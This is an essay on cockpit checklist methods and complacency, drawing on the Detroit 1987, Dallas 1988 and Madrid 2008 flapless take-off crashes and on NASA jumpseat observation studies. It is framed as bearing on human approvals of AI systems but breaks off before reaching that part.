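# Checklist complacency and challenge-response design in aviation cockpits, and what they offer human sign-offs on AI systems

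## How a cockpit checklist works

A cockpit checklist is a short list of items that pilots read out and confirm before each new phase of a flight, to make sure they have set up the aircraft correctly. Airline crews run the same lists many times a week and nearly always find everything in order, so their experience bears on what makes people really check something they must approve again and again. People who oversee artificial intelligence now face the same problem. A sign-off on an AI system is a human approval without which the system may not take an action or go on running. It may cover a single command or the renewal of the system's whole permission to operate.

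*Human Factors of Flight-Deck Checklists* (Degani and Wiener, 1990), a study for NASA, noted that other industries have traditionally looked to aviation for guidance on checklists. Regulators and airlines have specified who reads, who acts, who looks and in what order, so one can see exactly where a check can fail.

The cockpit checklist goes back to a crash on October 30, 1935, when a very experienced crew took off from Wright Field in the Boeing Model 299, the prototype of the B-17 bomber. The nose rose much too high, and at about 300 feet the aircraft stalled, fell back onto a field and burned. Major Ployer Hill, who headed the field's flying branch, died. Investigators found the cause in the tail, which survived the fire. An internal lock was still holding the elevator, the hinged surface that raises and lowers the nose. The board of inquiry thought any pilot was unlikely to discover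 the lock before it was too late. *Checklist Imperative*, by the pilot and safety writer James Albright (2017), reprints this account from the historian Walter Boyne. Printed hints for pilots had existed since the First World War, but pilots had to memorize them. After the crash, Army Air Corps staff wrote lists for take-off, flight, before landing and after landing, and the practice spread.

### Normal and emergency lists

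Crews use a normal checklist on every flight, with separate parts for phases such as engine start, taxi, take-off and landing. They use an emergency or "abnormal" checklist only when something has gone wrong. Degani and Wiener thought the main difference between the two was how often pilots use them. A pilot on short routes may go through the normal lists three to ten times a day, but very rarely needs an emergency list on a passenger flight. Pilots also know that a missed step in an emergency can turn a routine fault into an accident, and Degani and Wiener doubted that they always bring the same awareness to the normal list. A recurring approval resembles the normal list more than the emergency one.

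US rules require airlines to have an approved check procedure so that pilots don't have to rely on memory for the items they must check. In most normal procedures, though, a pilot first performs a flow, a fixed sequence of settings made from memory while moving across the panels. The checklist that follows can be much shorter. According to Barshi (2016), a NASA guide to designing cockpit procedures, it needs only two kinds of item. Critical items, such as setting the flaps, would directly endanger the flight if omitted. Representative items stand for a whole group of actions. For example, if all the engine readings are in the green, the pilots must have carried out the start sequence correctly. When crews work through a list without a flow first, as in an emergency, the list has to contain every action.

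### One item from call to cross-check

During an approach, one pilot flies and the other monitors the flight path and the aircraft's systems. In *Standard Operating Procedures and Pilot Monitoring Duties for Flight Deck Crewmembers* (2017), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) advises airlines not to depend on the checklist to get the landing gear down. Crews should instead lower it at a set event in the flight, such as meeting the glide slope, the radio beam that leads down to the runway. The gear should therefore already be down when the crew reaches that line of the normal checklist.

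The flying pilot calls for the before-landing checklist, and the monitoring pilot reads out "landing gear". The flying pilot looks at the gear handle and at the three lights that turn green when the wheels have locked in place, and answers "down, three green". Barshi recommends a slightly fuller reply, "down, locked, 3 greens", explaining that its parts refer to the position of the handle, the state of the gear, and the lights that confirm it. The lights are needed as evidence that the wheels came down, because the handle's position proves only that someone moved it.

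The monitoring pilot then looks at the same handle and lights and goes on to the next line only if they match the answer. CASA's *Aircraft checklists* (2024), guidance from the Australian regulator, includes a similar exchange, in which a monitoring pilot who is not satisfied must resolve it with the other pilot using an agreed protocol. When the last item is done, the monitoring pilot announces that the checklist is complete.

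Airlines differ most on this second look. In some versions Barshi describes, the reader checks each item independently, sometimes pointing at the control. In others, the reader hears the answer and moves on. The FAA's guidance also varies. Its 2017 circular recommends that both pilots confirm and answer for the gear and flaps. In Order 8900.1, its handbook for inspectors, which Albright reproduces, the agency considers this less critical on large airliners because they have several warning systems for the same items.

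### Do-verify and challenge-do-verify

In the same handbook the FAA defines two methods of running a checklist. They differ in when the pilots act. Under do-verify:

1. The pilots set the controls from memory in a flow, and nobody reads anything out beforehand.
2. When they have finished all the actions, one of them reads the list.
3. They verify each item as the reader comes to it.

Under challenge-do-verify, which pilots also know as read-do:

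1. One pilot reads an item aloud before anyone touches the control.
2. The other pilot takes the action and answers.
3. The crew verifies that the action has taken place.
4. Only then does the reader go on to the next item, always in the same order.

The FAA considers challenge-do-verify deliberate and systematic. It keeps both pilots involved and lets the second object before the first acts. However, it is rigid, because the two cannot work on different tasks at the same time. Do-verify is faster and lets them divide the work, but the FAA judges that it carries a "higher inherent risk" that the crew will miss an item.

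Even so, the inspectors may approve either method for normal checklists. For emergency and other non-normal checklists, they should refuse do-verify unless the airline can provide substantial evidence that it works there. The FAA's reasons are that crews seldom use these lists, many of the procedures are hard to arrange into a memorable flow, and working line by line helps people under stress. Barshi makes the same distinction based on how often pilots perform the procedures. They perform normal ones often enough to rely on a memorized flow, but emergency ones so rarely that they should not rely on memory for any part of them.

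Airlines have traditionally preferred do-verify for normal checklists. The FAA circular describes a flow followed by a checklist as the pattern for most normal procedures, and CASA reports that current practice favours do-verify. Some pilots, including Albright, instead argue for challenge-do-verify on nearly every list.

### The trouble with "challenge-response"

The term "challenge-response" has opposite meanings in this literature. Degani and Wiener use it for a check that pilots make after configuring the aircraft, which the FAA calls "do-verify". They call the line-by-line method the "do-list". But in *Going with the Flow*, an article in Flying, a pilot uses "challenge-response" for the line-by-line method and contrasts it with do-verify.

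PRISM Solutions' *Cockpit Checklist Fundamentals* (2023), a research brief, contains both usages. It includes an extract from Degani and Wiener and a 1995 FAA text according to which people often call challenge-do-verify the challenge-response method. The brief's own summary also equates "do-list" with do-verify.

| Source | Set everything, then check | Read, act and confirm item by item |
|---|---|---|
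| FAA Order 8900.1, in Albright | do-verify | challenge-do-verify |
| Degani and Wiener | challenge-response | do-list |
| Flying | do-verify | challenge-response |
| PRISM Solutions, summary | do-list or do-verify | challenge and reply |
| CASA | checklist | worklist |

Using "challenge-response" only for the spoken exchange, in which one pilot reads and the other checks and answers, removes the confusion. Flight Safety Foundation's *Studies Suggest Methods for Optimizing Checklist Design and Crew Performance* (1995) uses the term this way and treats the exchange as the same for a "do list" and a "verification list". The FAA's two terms describe when the pilot acts, which is a separate choice from who speaks.

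### Two kinds of redundancy

A checklist protects a flight by giving the crew more than one chance to get an item right. Degani and Wiener call this configuration redundancy when the crew sets an item and then checks it separately, and mutual redundancy when two people check the same item.

Do-verify provides both configuration redundancy and mutual redundancy. The pilots complete the flow first and then run the list, and in Degani and Wiener's description both pilots verify each item during this second pass. Challenge-do-verify lacks configuration redundancy because the pilots set and confirm each item in one step and never return to it. It keeps mutual redundancy as long as the pilot reading the list watches the control. When one pilot runs a list alone and in silence, mutual redundancy is lost too.

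The FAA rates do-verify as more likely to let an item slip than challenge-do-verify, even though its second pass over the items should make it safer. Nothing prompts the pilot before each action during a do-verify flow, so it is easier to forget one. Challenge-do-verify prompts each action, but if the crew still misses an item, there is no second pass to catch it. Degani and Wiener warned that a mistake can easily go unnoticed in that method once something interrupts the sequence.

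The value of the second pass depends on whether the pilot looks at each item afresh. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pilot forgets an item in one flow out of 1,000, and that the later check misses an unset item one time in 100. If the two failures are independent, the item stays unset on one flight in 100,000. But if the pilot answers from the memory of having done the flow, the check will fail on nearly all the flights where the flow failed, and the rate rises towards one in 1,000. Barshi gives a reason to expect something like this: once people have the impression that they have done something, calling for it again is unlikely to change that impression.

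### Three items, both ways

A short checklist before take-off might have three items: flaps, trim and fuel. The flaps are panels on the wing that give extra lift at low speed, the trim setting keeps the nose in balance, and the fuel item covers the pumps that feed the engines. In this example, the captain reads the list, and the first officer sets the controls and answers.

In do-verify, a first officer might set the flaps to 15, be interrupted by a radio call, and then go on to the fuel pumps without setting the trim. When the captain reads "trim" from the checklist, the first officer can look, see the wrong value and correct it. The omission is then a trapped error, one that somebody notices and corrects before it has consequences. But a first officer who remembers doing the flow may answer "set" without looking. The procedure then catches the error only if the captain checks the indicator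 before moving on to the next line.

In challenge-do-verify, the captain reads "flaps", and the first officer moves the lever and answers "fifteen". If a radio call then interrupts them, the captain may resume at "fuel" and skip the trim, because a paper card has no pointer to mark their place. Many electronic checklists remove this weakness. Neither pilot has said anything false, but the trim remains unset and the list will not bring them back to it. The FAA advises a crew that has lost its place to repeat the section from the beginning, but this helps only if the pilots realise they have lost it.

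Crews catch a wrong setting differently from a skipped one. Suppose the first officer hears "trim", sets the wrong number and reports the right one. In challenge-do-verify, only the captain can catch this, by watching the indicator. In do-verify, the first officer would have made the same mistake earlier, during the flow, and would get a second look when the captain read the list. But in challenge-do-verify the first officer has a hand on the trim control when answering, while do-verify requires only a spoken reply about a control the first officer believes, from memory, is already set correctly.

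## Three take-offs without flaps: Detroit 1987, Dallas 1988, Madrid 2008

Between 1987 and 2008, three airliners crashed on take-off because their crews had not extended the flaps, and 324 people died. Each crew had a checklist item that should have exposed the mistake. The Detroit crew never ran the checklist. At Dallas, one crew member read out the item and another gave the expected answer, although the flaps were up. The Madrid crew had to restart their preparations after a technical fault, and missed the flaps at four points.

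### Why a jet needs flaps and slats

An airliner's bare wing produces too little lift at take-off speed, which is much lower than cruising speed, so pilots extend flaps from the back edge of the wing and slats from the front edge. The flaps make the wing more curved, which gives more lift at the same speed. The slats let the wing meet the air at a steeper angle before it stalls. In a stall, the air stops following the upper surface and the lift can drop abruptly.

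Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked out what this meant for the two American flights. The FAA's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, N312RC*, an account based on the NTSB's investigation, gives the Detroit figures below, and the NTSB's *Delta Air Lines, Inc. Boeing 727-232, N473DA, Dallas-Fort Worth International Airport, Texas* (1989) gives the Dallas figures.

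| Speed in knots | Detroit | Dallas |
|---|---|---|
| Stall with flaps and slats in the planned position | 122–124 | 120 |
| Planned speed for raising the nose | 144 | 131 |
| Stall with flaps and slats retracted | 170 | 154 |
| Actual lift-off | about 168 | about 158 |

Both crews thought the flaps and slats were extended, and raised the nose at a speed that would have been safe if they had been. Without them, that speed was well below the stalling speed. Lift grows with the square of speed, so we can work out the missing lift from the stalling speeds. With flaps and slats extended, the Detroit aircraft could have produced about 1.9 times as much lift at any given speed, and the Dallas aircraft about 1.6 times as much.

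There was no sign of the mistake on the runway. According to Boeing, flap and slat position makes almost no difference to how quickly a 727 accelerates on the ground. Both aircraft gathered speed as the pilots expected, and the trouble began only when they tried to lift off.

### Detroit: the list nobody ran

Northwest Airlines Flight 255, a McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, left its gate at Detroit at about 8:32 pm on August 16, 1987, with 155 people on board. The pilots had worked for Republic Airlines until Northwest bought it the year before. Republic had put the flaps on its taxi checklist because the manufacturer recommended extending them as the aircraft began to taxi, to protect the engines from debris. The first officer extended them without having to tell the captain. Northwest staff told the NTSB's investigators that extending the flaps at that point had become a very strong habit among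 DC-9 first officers.

The habit depended on being at the start of the taxi, close to the terminal, and that evening the first officer was busy with other things then. The wind had shifted, and the tower was changing the runway in use. The crew's paperwork assumed one of the two runways numbered 21, but the controller told them to expect runway 3 Center. The first officer had to copy down a new recorded weather message and check whether the aircraft was light enough for the new runway. It weighed 144,047 pounds, which was within the limit of at least 145,100.

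Meanwhile the captain missed the turn at taxiway Charlie. The first officer had not switched to the next controller's radio frequency, so he had to call the previous controller again for directions. By the time he had finished with the weather and the take-off figures, the aircraft was well past the place where he would normally have lowered the flaps. The NTSB thought he may have believed he had already lowered them, because on other flights he always had by then, but it could not establish this conclusively.

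Alan Dean and Shawn Pruchnicki, two airline safety specialists, give the same explanation for the missing checklist in *Deadly Omissions* (2008). They argue that starting to taxi and being near the gate normally remind pilots to run the taxi checklist. Once the crew had left the terminal behind, their surroundings prompted them to run a different list. As they neared the runway, the first officer recited the items on the before-takeoff checklist, although the captain had not called for it. But of the three checklists before take-off, only the taxi checklist included the flaps.

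Under this procedure, the first officer would set the flaps from habit, and the crew would then verify them with the taxi checklist. These steps were meant to be redundant, but the same cue prompted both, so a single disruption removed both. The captain could have restored the second step by calling for the taxi checklist, as the procedures required, but he had called only for the checklist before engine start. The NTSB concluded that he had come to depend on the first officer to start checklists, which left nobody to back up the first officer's memory.

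The aircraft lifted off near the end of the runway. Half a second later the control columns began to shake, warning of an approaching stall. The crew had been hearing about windshear, a sudden change in the wind, all through the taxi, and the NTSB thought they mistook the stall warning for a sign of it. The aircraft rolled from side to side and hit a light pole 2,760 feet beyond the runway. With flaps and slats set, it would have cleared that spot by 600 feet. The crash killed 148 passengers, all six crew members and two people on the ground. One passenger, a four-year-old child, survived.

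The NTSB's *Northwest Airlines Flight 255, McDonnell Douglas DC-9-82, N312RC* (1988) gives the probable cause as the crew's omission of the taxi checklist, which should have confirmed that the flaps and slats were extended. It names the loss of electrical power to the take-off warning system as a contributing factor. Its formal findings state that the pilots "did not check the configuration of the airplane" because they had skipped that checklist.

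### Dallas: "fifteen, fifteen, green light"

Delta Air Lines Flight 1141 crashed at Dallas-Fort Worth on August 31, 1988, killing 14 of the 108 people on board. The Boeing 727 had a third crew member in the cockpit, the second officer, who read the checklists aloud. On the ground, the first officer normally answered.

Delta expected the first officer to lower the flaps, again without announcing it, once the aircraft had left the ramp. At about that point a controller told the crew to give way to another aircraft, and the pilots started discussing where it was. When they moved off again, the second officer began the taxi checklist, and the first officer was busy answering it. He then had a long conversation with a flight attendant. The NTSB concluded that these interruptions had caused him to skip a whole segment of his routine.

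The crew still had time to catch the mistake, because the taxi lasted about 25 minutes. But the captain had shut down one of the three engines to save fuel in the queue, and the crew postponed the rest of the taxi checklist, including the flaps, until they restarted the engine. They began the restart at 8:57:42, believing they were fourth in line. Less than a minute later the controller sent them onto the runway ahead of the aircraft in front of them.

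Until then the crew had run their checklists in an orderly way, but here they sound rushed on the cockpit recording. According to the transcript, the second officer went through ten items, from the shoulder harnesses to the transponder, and declared the lists complete 22 seconds after he began. The second item was "flaps", and the first officer answered "fifteen, fifteen, green light".

The NTSB found that less than one second passed between challenge and response. Each part of the first officer's answer should have reported something he saw. The two fifteens are the readings of separate gauges for the inner and outer flaps, and the green light shows that the slats are out. To answer from observation, he had to hear the word, look at the center panel, read two dials and a light, and start to speak, whereas he could answer from memory without looking at the panel.

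The interval alone doesn't show whether he looked, because the items always come in the same order and a pilot can check the gauges just before the reader gets to them. The NTSB also considered whether he had glanced hurriedly and misread the gauges. The needles point to nine o'clock when the flaps are up and to three o'clock at fifteen degrees, so they lie flat in both positions and someone might confuse the two. But a glance could not explain the last part of the answer, because the light beside the gauges was off. The NTSB therefore concluded that he had answered without looking. This is an inference, and the investigators conceded in the same analysis that they could not know whether he had looked. The three crew members testified that they would have checked the indicators by habit, but none remembered doing so on that flight.

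Some parties to the investigation suggested that the answer had been at least partly true, with the slats and outer flaps extended and only the inner flaps retracted. The NTSB compared this with wind tunnel data and a test flight. An aircraft in that state would have left the ground at about 150 knots, and ten seconds later it would have been about 100 feet up and climbing. Flight 1141 left the ground at 158 knots and never got much above 20 feet, which matched a wing with all flaps and slats retracted. Nobody could have raised the flaps during the take-off, because this takes about 20 seconds and the aircraft was rolling out of control within four seconds of lift-off.

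The other two people in the cockpit did not catch the false answer either. The captain was steering onto the runway, and the second officer was hurrying through the list. As the engines came up to power, the second officer noticed that a green light for the air-conditioning system had not come on. This was another clue, because the light could not come on while the inner flaps were up. He did not mention it because the crew did not need that system for the flight.

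The NTSB traced part of the problem to how Delta ran its cockpits. In 1987, after a series of incidents that included a landing at the wrong airport, FAA inspectors had found lapses of discipline and poor coordination among Delta's crews. They blamed a lack of clear guidance from the people who wrote the procedures, and recommended that Delta publish specific duties for each crew member. Delta's head of operations replied that the airline left many elements of its procedures "to the discretion of the captain". After the crash, investigators asked Delta pilots, instructors and managers who was responsible for checking the flap position and got different answers, which meant that a second person would check the flaps only if they happened to think of it.

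The NTSB named two probable causes, the pilots' inadequate cockpit discipline and the failure of the take-off warning. It listed Delta's slowness to change and the FAA's weak follow-up as contributing factors. One board member, Jim Burnett, thought this too lenient and wanted both organizations named among the direct causes. He pointed out that Delta had left the inspectors' recommendations on hold for a year, then made comprehensive changes within six months of the crash. Delta introduced a checklist in February 1989 in which the first officer verifies the flaps during the taxi and both pilots verify them again just before take-off.

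### Madrid: four missed chances

Spanair Flight 5022 crashed at Madrid-Barajas on August 20, 2008, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The aircraft was an MD-82, the same type as the one at Detroit.

The Madrid crew had already set the flaps correctly once that day. According to FlightGlobal, they lowered them to 11 degrees when they first left the gate, at 13:06. Lacagnina (2012) writes in *Lift Deficit* that they abandoned that departure because of an abnormally high air temperature reading and taxied back to the ramp to have the problem fixed. After an hour's delay, they taxied out again without extending the flaps.

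Spain's accident commission, CIAIAC, identified four points in the second departure at which the crew should have set or noticed the flaps. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the list:

1. The after-start checklist called for the crew to select the flaps and slats, and they did not move the lever.
2. The same checklist called for a cross-check of the lever and the indicator lights, which they did not make.
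3. The taxi checklist included the flaps and slats under the take-off briefing, and they left that check out.
4. The last checklist before take-off ended with a visual check of the "final items". The crew went through it, but it "was not a real check" of what the instruments showed.

The interruption at Madrid differed from those at Detroit and Dallas, where events during the taxi pulled the first officer away partway through a routine. The Spanair crew had completed most of the routine once and had to repeat it from the beginning while running late. They also remembered lowering the flaps about an hour earlier, which may have made it harder to notice that they had not done so again. The Aviation Safety Network's list of contributing factors from the Spanish findings includes poor crew coordination, which failed to keep the crew to their procedures when "unscheduled interruptions" disturbed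 the preparations.

Spanair's checklists gave the crew more chances to catch unset flaps than Republic's had. A crew that skipped the flaps after engine start would be prompted to check them again during the taxi and once more at the end of the runway. The final check was the best placed, because it came after every likely interruption. Yet it failed much as the check at Dallas had, with the crew performing it but not taking in the instruments.

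In *Revisión Independiente* (2012), COPAC, the professional college of Spain's commercial pilots, disputed the official report on the Madrid accident. COPAC wanted to correct points that it believed led readers to misinterpret the conclusions, and it argued that the report did not fulfill the purpose of an accident investigation.

### Why the warnings stayed silent

All three aircraft had a take-off warning, an alarm that sounds if a pilot pushes the throttles forward while the flaps or slats are in the wrong position. It should have stopped each flight on the runway, but it failed to sound in all three cases.

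At Detroit the take-off warning had no electrical power. Investigators recovered the warning unit almost undamaged, and it worked when they tried it in another aircraft. When this type of aircraft stalls, two electronic voices say "stall" with a slight delay between them, but the cockpit recording from Flight 255 has only one. The missing voice drew its power from the same supply as the take-off warning, so that supply must have been dead. The NTSB traced the loss to a circuit breaker behind the captain's seat. Investigators could not determine whether someone had pulled it, it had tripped unnoticed, or it had looked closed without passing current.

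The warning unit had a failure light, but it responded only to faults inside the unit, as the NTSB (1988) noted in its letter to the FAA. The NTSB wanted a light that would also show a loss of power. The FAA was more concerned that crews were deliberately switching the warning off. Many crews taxied on one engine, and pushing that engine's throttle forward could set off a false alarm, which gave them a motive to pull the circuit breaker. In 1990 the FAA ordered a change so that the alarm would sound only when both throttles moved forward together. The NTSB accepted this solution, although the recording from Flight 255 contained no false alarms in its last half hour.

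The Dallas aircraft had a faulty alarm switch. Moving the third engine's throttle should have pressed a small plunger and armed the alarm. Investigators found that the switch was corroded and that its adjusting tab was bent by 15 to 20 degrees, when Boeing's manual allowed a quarter of a degree. In tests the switch worked only some of the time. Boeing doubted that the parts had become misaligned before the crash, but agreed that corrosion could have affected the switch. Three weeks earlier, a mechanic had recorded that the alarm horn was "weak and intermittent". Maintenance staff replaced the horn, but the NTSB thought the real fault had probably remained.

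After Detroit, the FAA prepared a bulletin telling its inspectors to review these warning systems at every airline. Headquarters approved it in June 1988. It reached the office responsible for Delta on August 30, the day before the Dallas crash, and the inspector mailed it to the airline two weeks later.

CIAIAC could not reliably establish why the alarm had failed at Madrid. The crew probably had not tested it there. La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people* (2009) reported from the interim findings that Spanair's manual required a test only before the first flight of the day. Two months after the accident, the airline began requiring a test before every flight. The NTSB had recommended the same for the Boeing 727 in 1989.

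Spain had already had a similar incident in June 2007, when a closely related aircraft, a DC-9-83 operated by MAP, took off from Lanzarote with its flaps and slats retracted. It rolled 63 degrees to the right and 60 to the left before the crew regained control and landed safely. An open circuit breaker had disabled the alarm. According to the FAA, the crew had not tested the alarm before starting the engines or checked the breaker, although their procedures called for both.

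The alarm failed in all three crashes, which is partly a selection effect. When the alarm works, a forgotten flap setting normally ends in nothing worse than an aborted take-off, and few people hear of it. Dean and Pruchnicki describe such a case from January 2008. The crew of a Bombardier CRJ200 broke off their taxi checklist to clear up a confusing instruction and never returned to it. When the first officer advanced the throttles, a "config flaps" warning sounded, and the captain stopped the aircraft at about 30 knots. Dean and Pruchnicki regard the working alarm as the only difference that mattered between this flight and Flight 255. They also mention many confidential reports from US airline crews who had failed to set their flaps properly. Little can therefore be inferred from the crashes about how often crews miss the flaps, only that the mistake becomes fatal when the alarm also fails.

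A backup like this is valuable only if it works. After the Dallas crash, FAA inspectors surveyed 1,190 Boeing 727s and found 35 anomalies in their take-off warnings, about three per hundred aircraft. Some were only adjustment problems. Like the second pass of a checklist, the alarm gives full protection only if its failures are independent of the crew's, and there are two reasons to doubt that they are.

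People have to keep the alarm working, and they do so through routine checks much like the one it backs up. At Lanzarote, before the same flight, the crew failed to set the flaps, test the alarm or notice the open circuit breaker. Crews who are careless or hurried with one routine check may well be careless or hurried with the others.

The other reason is that a pilot who hears no alarm cannot tell whether the flaps are set or the alarm has failed, and will naturally assume the flaps are set. The NTSB thought the silence at Detroit had strengthened the crew's belief that the aircraft was ready. At the hearing into that accident, a professor of management science described complacency as a "relaxing of one's guard" and said that very reliable equipment would produce it.

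Designers can replace silence with a positive signal, but somebody still has to look at it. The CRJ200 displayed a message on a screen when the aircraft was correctly set for take-off. The message was not there that day, but the first officer read it out as present and later said he thought he had seen it, an example of expectation bias. The audible warning that sounded a few seconds later did not depend on where he was looking.

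A working alarm prevents an accident only if the crew responds to it. In August 1999 a LAPA Boeing 737 began its take-off from Buenos Aires with the flaps retracted. The warning sounded, but the pilots continued the take-off, and 67 people died.

### What the NTSB asked for after Detroit

In December 1968, nearly two decades before the Detroit hearing, a Pan American cargo jet also crashed on take-off with its flaps retracted and its alarm silent. The crew of that flight, in Alaska, had been hurrying to meet a deadline from air traffic control. The NTSB blamed an inadequate checklist, among other things. At the Detroit hearing, it asked experts what anyone knew about making a checklist that works.

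A professor of management science testified that he knew of no research on how to design a checklist and had found nothing in his own library. A couple of engineering handbooks had an entry, but about all they advised was that the type should be visible and the list easy to handle. A NASA psychologist did not know of any research either. He said that in simulator studies, crews varied widely in how they used their checklists, and those who followed the spoken challenge and response "by the book" tended to make fewer errors. He thought there were probably many correct ways to do a checklist, and that what mattered was for everyone to agree on one and follow it every time.

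The simulator finding does not prove that the checklist format itself prevented the errors, because crews who are careful with checklists are probably careful in other ways. It also does not show which format is best. In recommendation A-88-68, the NTSB asked the FAA to bring together researchers from NASA, the industry and pilot groups to determine whether any method of presenting a checklist "produces better performance". Other recommendations called for rigorous adherence to existing checklist procedures and more training in teamwork.

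The FAA commissioned a study of paper checklists from the Volpe center, a government transport research institute, which published it in April 1991. The agency used the results to advise its inspectors on checklist legibility, including print size and style. NASA had published Degani and Wiener's study of the normal checklist in May 1990. The NTSB told the FAA that the agency's action had not met the recommendation. It thought experts could use the two studies together as a basis for fully examining the errors that checklists themselves cause and how crews misuse them.

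## What observers in the cockpit saw: the NASA studies of 1990 and 2010

The three crashes reveal little about how pilots run checklists on flights that land safely, as nearly all do. In two studies for NASA, a researcher observed such flights from the jumpseat, the spare seat behind the pilots, and noted what the crew did. In 1990, Degani and Wiener described the habits they saw but did not count them. In *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, Dismukes and Berman (2010) counted every departure from the written procedures that their observer could see.

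### Habits on 72 flights

Degani and Wiener watched 42 crews from one US airline on 72 flights in Boeing 737s and 757s, about 140 hours of flying. They did not tell the crews exactly what they were studying. They also interviewed ten captains and five first officers from seven large US airlines, and read reports pilots had voluntarily sent to NASA about their own mistakes.

Some pilots recited the lists from memory. On several night flights, a pilot took the card out of its slot but didn't turn on a light to read it. Others touched the card but left it in place while they recited. One flight engineer on a Boeing 727 ran the entire checklist for a trip from memory, with his card wedged in a crack at the edge of his panel.

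In other cockpits the reader used the card but never looked up to check that the answer was true, so the crew lost mutual redundancy. The pilot answering often gave the correct response as soon as he heard the challenge, without checking the control. He was relying on his memory of having set the item, so the crew also lost configuration redundancy. This was clearest on approach, when crews are busy. If both pilots behaved this way, a cockpit recording would contain a complete and correct checklist even though neither had checked the controls.

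In several crews, the reader also called a number of items in one breath, and the other pilot replied with a string of answers. This required both pilots to remember the order of the items and which ones they had finished. When the lists were long, some pilots saved time by setting switches as they read them out, which turned do-verify into challenge-do-verify. Many also dropped or mumbled the call that a checklist was complete, so the only sign of completion was the card going back into its slot.

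Some of the pilots who answered without looking gave all the answers first, then looked over the panel to see whether they were true. Others ran their own list from memory just before take-off. Degani and Wiener thought these pilots sensed how poor the official check had become. Their private checks may well have been more careful than the official one, but they depended on having a quiet moment, and the other pilot could not tell whether they had been done.

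They give a count only for the Boeing 757, which had a short checklist at this airline. Two of the six 757 crews they watched each left out the checklists from taxi to landing on one leg. Both legs were short, came after a long one and ended the day's flying. In both cases the captain was the monitoring pilot, whose job was to read the list, and the first officer made no comment. Six crews are too few to estimate a rate. The study gives no count for the other habits, so it shows that they existed at a well-run airline working at an ordinary pace, but not how common they were.

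### The count of 2010

Berman, an airline pilot, observed 60 flights at three airlines between 2005 and 2008. He studied each airline's manual beforehand, took notes during the flight and wrote them up right afterwards. Dismukes and Berman recorded "deviations" rather than errors, because some departures from procedure were sensible. A pilot who is listening to a controller may be right to make a routine callout late.

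They counted 899 deviations. Monitoring accounted for 391 of them, checklist use for 194, and the primary procedures, such as setting up systems and programming the flight computer, for the other 314. The average flight had 15 deviations, 3.2 of them in checklist use. Berman saw no more than two checklist deviations on 31 flights and between three and 13 on the other 29.

| Checklist deviation | Number | Caught and corrected |
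|---|---|---|
| Skipped the flow and set items while reading the list | 48 | 1 |
| Answered without looking | 43 | 7 |
| Omitted an item, or did it incompletely or wrongly | 42 | 6 |
| Started the list at a bad time | 31 | 4 |
| Ran the list from memory | 17 | 0 |
| Did not start the list | 13 | 10 |
| Total | 194 | 28 |

In the most common deviation, a pilot skips the flow and goes straight to the checklist. Items on the list are then checked once instead of twice, and items that are only in the flow are not checked at all. At one airline, the flow during descent included a scan of the flight instruments for failure warnings that the checklist did not repeat, so pilots who skipped the flow left out the scan. Most of the crews Berman watched ran that checklist this way, and Dismukes and Berman took this as a hint that the procedure did not suit the conditions in which crews had to use it.

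"Answered without looking" also covers pilots who looked too late, and pilots who looked and still gave a false answer. *Designing a Better Error Trap* (Berman and Dismukes, 2010), a magazine article on the same flights, gives an example of each extreme. One captain answered "closed" to the challenge "doors?" while looking down at his flight bag. A panel above him showed that the aft cargo door was open, and the first officer caught the mistake. Another captain answered "on" while looking straight at the switch for a valve that was off. The valve supplies air from the auxiliary power unit, a small engine in the tail.

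### What crews caught

Somebody caught and corrected 161 of the 899 deviations, or 18%. This slightly overstates the pilots' share, because it includes 17 that air traffic controllers caught and 11 that Berman pointed out himself. The captains and first officers caught 129, about 14%.

People also corrected 14% of checklist deviations, or 28 of 194. Ten of those 28 were checklists that nobody had started until the other pilot suggested running them. Once a list was due to be read or under way, people corrected only 18 of 181 deviations, about 10%. Pilots seem to notice a missing checklist far more readily than one that is not done properly. They corrected one of the 48 skipped flows and none of the 17 recitals from memory.

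An uncorrected deviation of this kind may do no harm, since a pilot can recite a list from memory with every switch in the right place. The primary procedures are a better test of the system of checks, because there the crew had done something wrong with the aircraft or its flight path, or had failed to act. Somebody caught 35% of those deviations, including 32 of the 62 wrong system settings. On one flight that Berman and Dismukes describe, the first officer left the pressurization system in the wrong mode during the flow. Setting the mode was an extra step that only a few of the airline's 737s needed. Two later checklists covered the panel, and the crew missed the wrong setting both times.

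Checklists sometimes worked as intended. One captain forgot to tune his navigation radio for the landing system before briefing the approach, and the crew caught the mistake when they reached that item on the approach checklist.

Other researchers have reported higher rates of correction. Dismukes and Berman cite a study of airline flights in which crews trapped 36% of errors, and a simulator study in which crews detected and dealt with 63%. Berman noted even trivial deviations, which pilots have less reason to correct, so the three figures do not measure quite the same thing.

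Captains caught 27.9% of the deviations first officers made while flying, but first officers caught 12.1% of those captains made while flying. Berman, observing from the jumpseat, could not tell whether first officers noticed fewer deviations or noticed them and kept quiet. Earlier simulator experiments suggest some of both. In them, first officers tended to hint at a problem where captains gave commands, and they were less likely to speak up if the captain would lose face. The most common reason pilots of either rank gave for staying silent was that the error seemed too minor to mention. A second person is therefore not a full second check if that person has to weigh each correction against the mood in the cockpit.

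### How high is the error rate?

Dismukes and Berman stress that crews did most things correctly. One airline's ten checklists contained 197 challenges and responses, and a pilot could deviate on each in several ways, such as not answering, using the wrong words or not looking. Allowing for all these opportunities, they put the deviation rate at "probably well under one percent", which is normal for skilled work.

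The estimated deviation rate depends on what counts as an opportunity. If each challenge and each response counts as one, 3.2 deviations per flight in 197 opportunities come to 1.6%. But many of the deviations concerned a whole list rather than a single item. Skipped flows, bad timing, lists recited from memory and lists never started add up to 109 deviations on 60 flights. If every flight had ten checklists, as at that airline, this is about one for every five or six lists. The other two types, which mostly concern single items, come to about 1.4 per flight, or 0.7% of the 197 challenges and responses. Pilots therefore rarely get a given item wrong, but crews quite often run a list in a way that weakens the check on everything in it.

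Berman recorded all these counts himself. Only one observer could travel on each flight, so we don't know how far a second would have agreed with him. He was sometimes too busy writing to see everything, and he recorded more checklist deviations in the aircraft he knew best. He judged whether a pilot had looked at an item by the direction of the pilot's head. He would therefore have missed a lapse when a pilot faced the panel but looked elsewhere, and wrongly recorded one when a pilot glanced at the item without turning. The crews also knew he was there, which may have made them more careful than usual. The counts are best read as rough proportions from three airlines.

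### Why a practiced check fails

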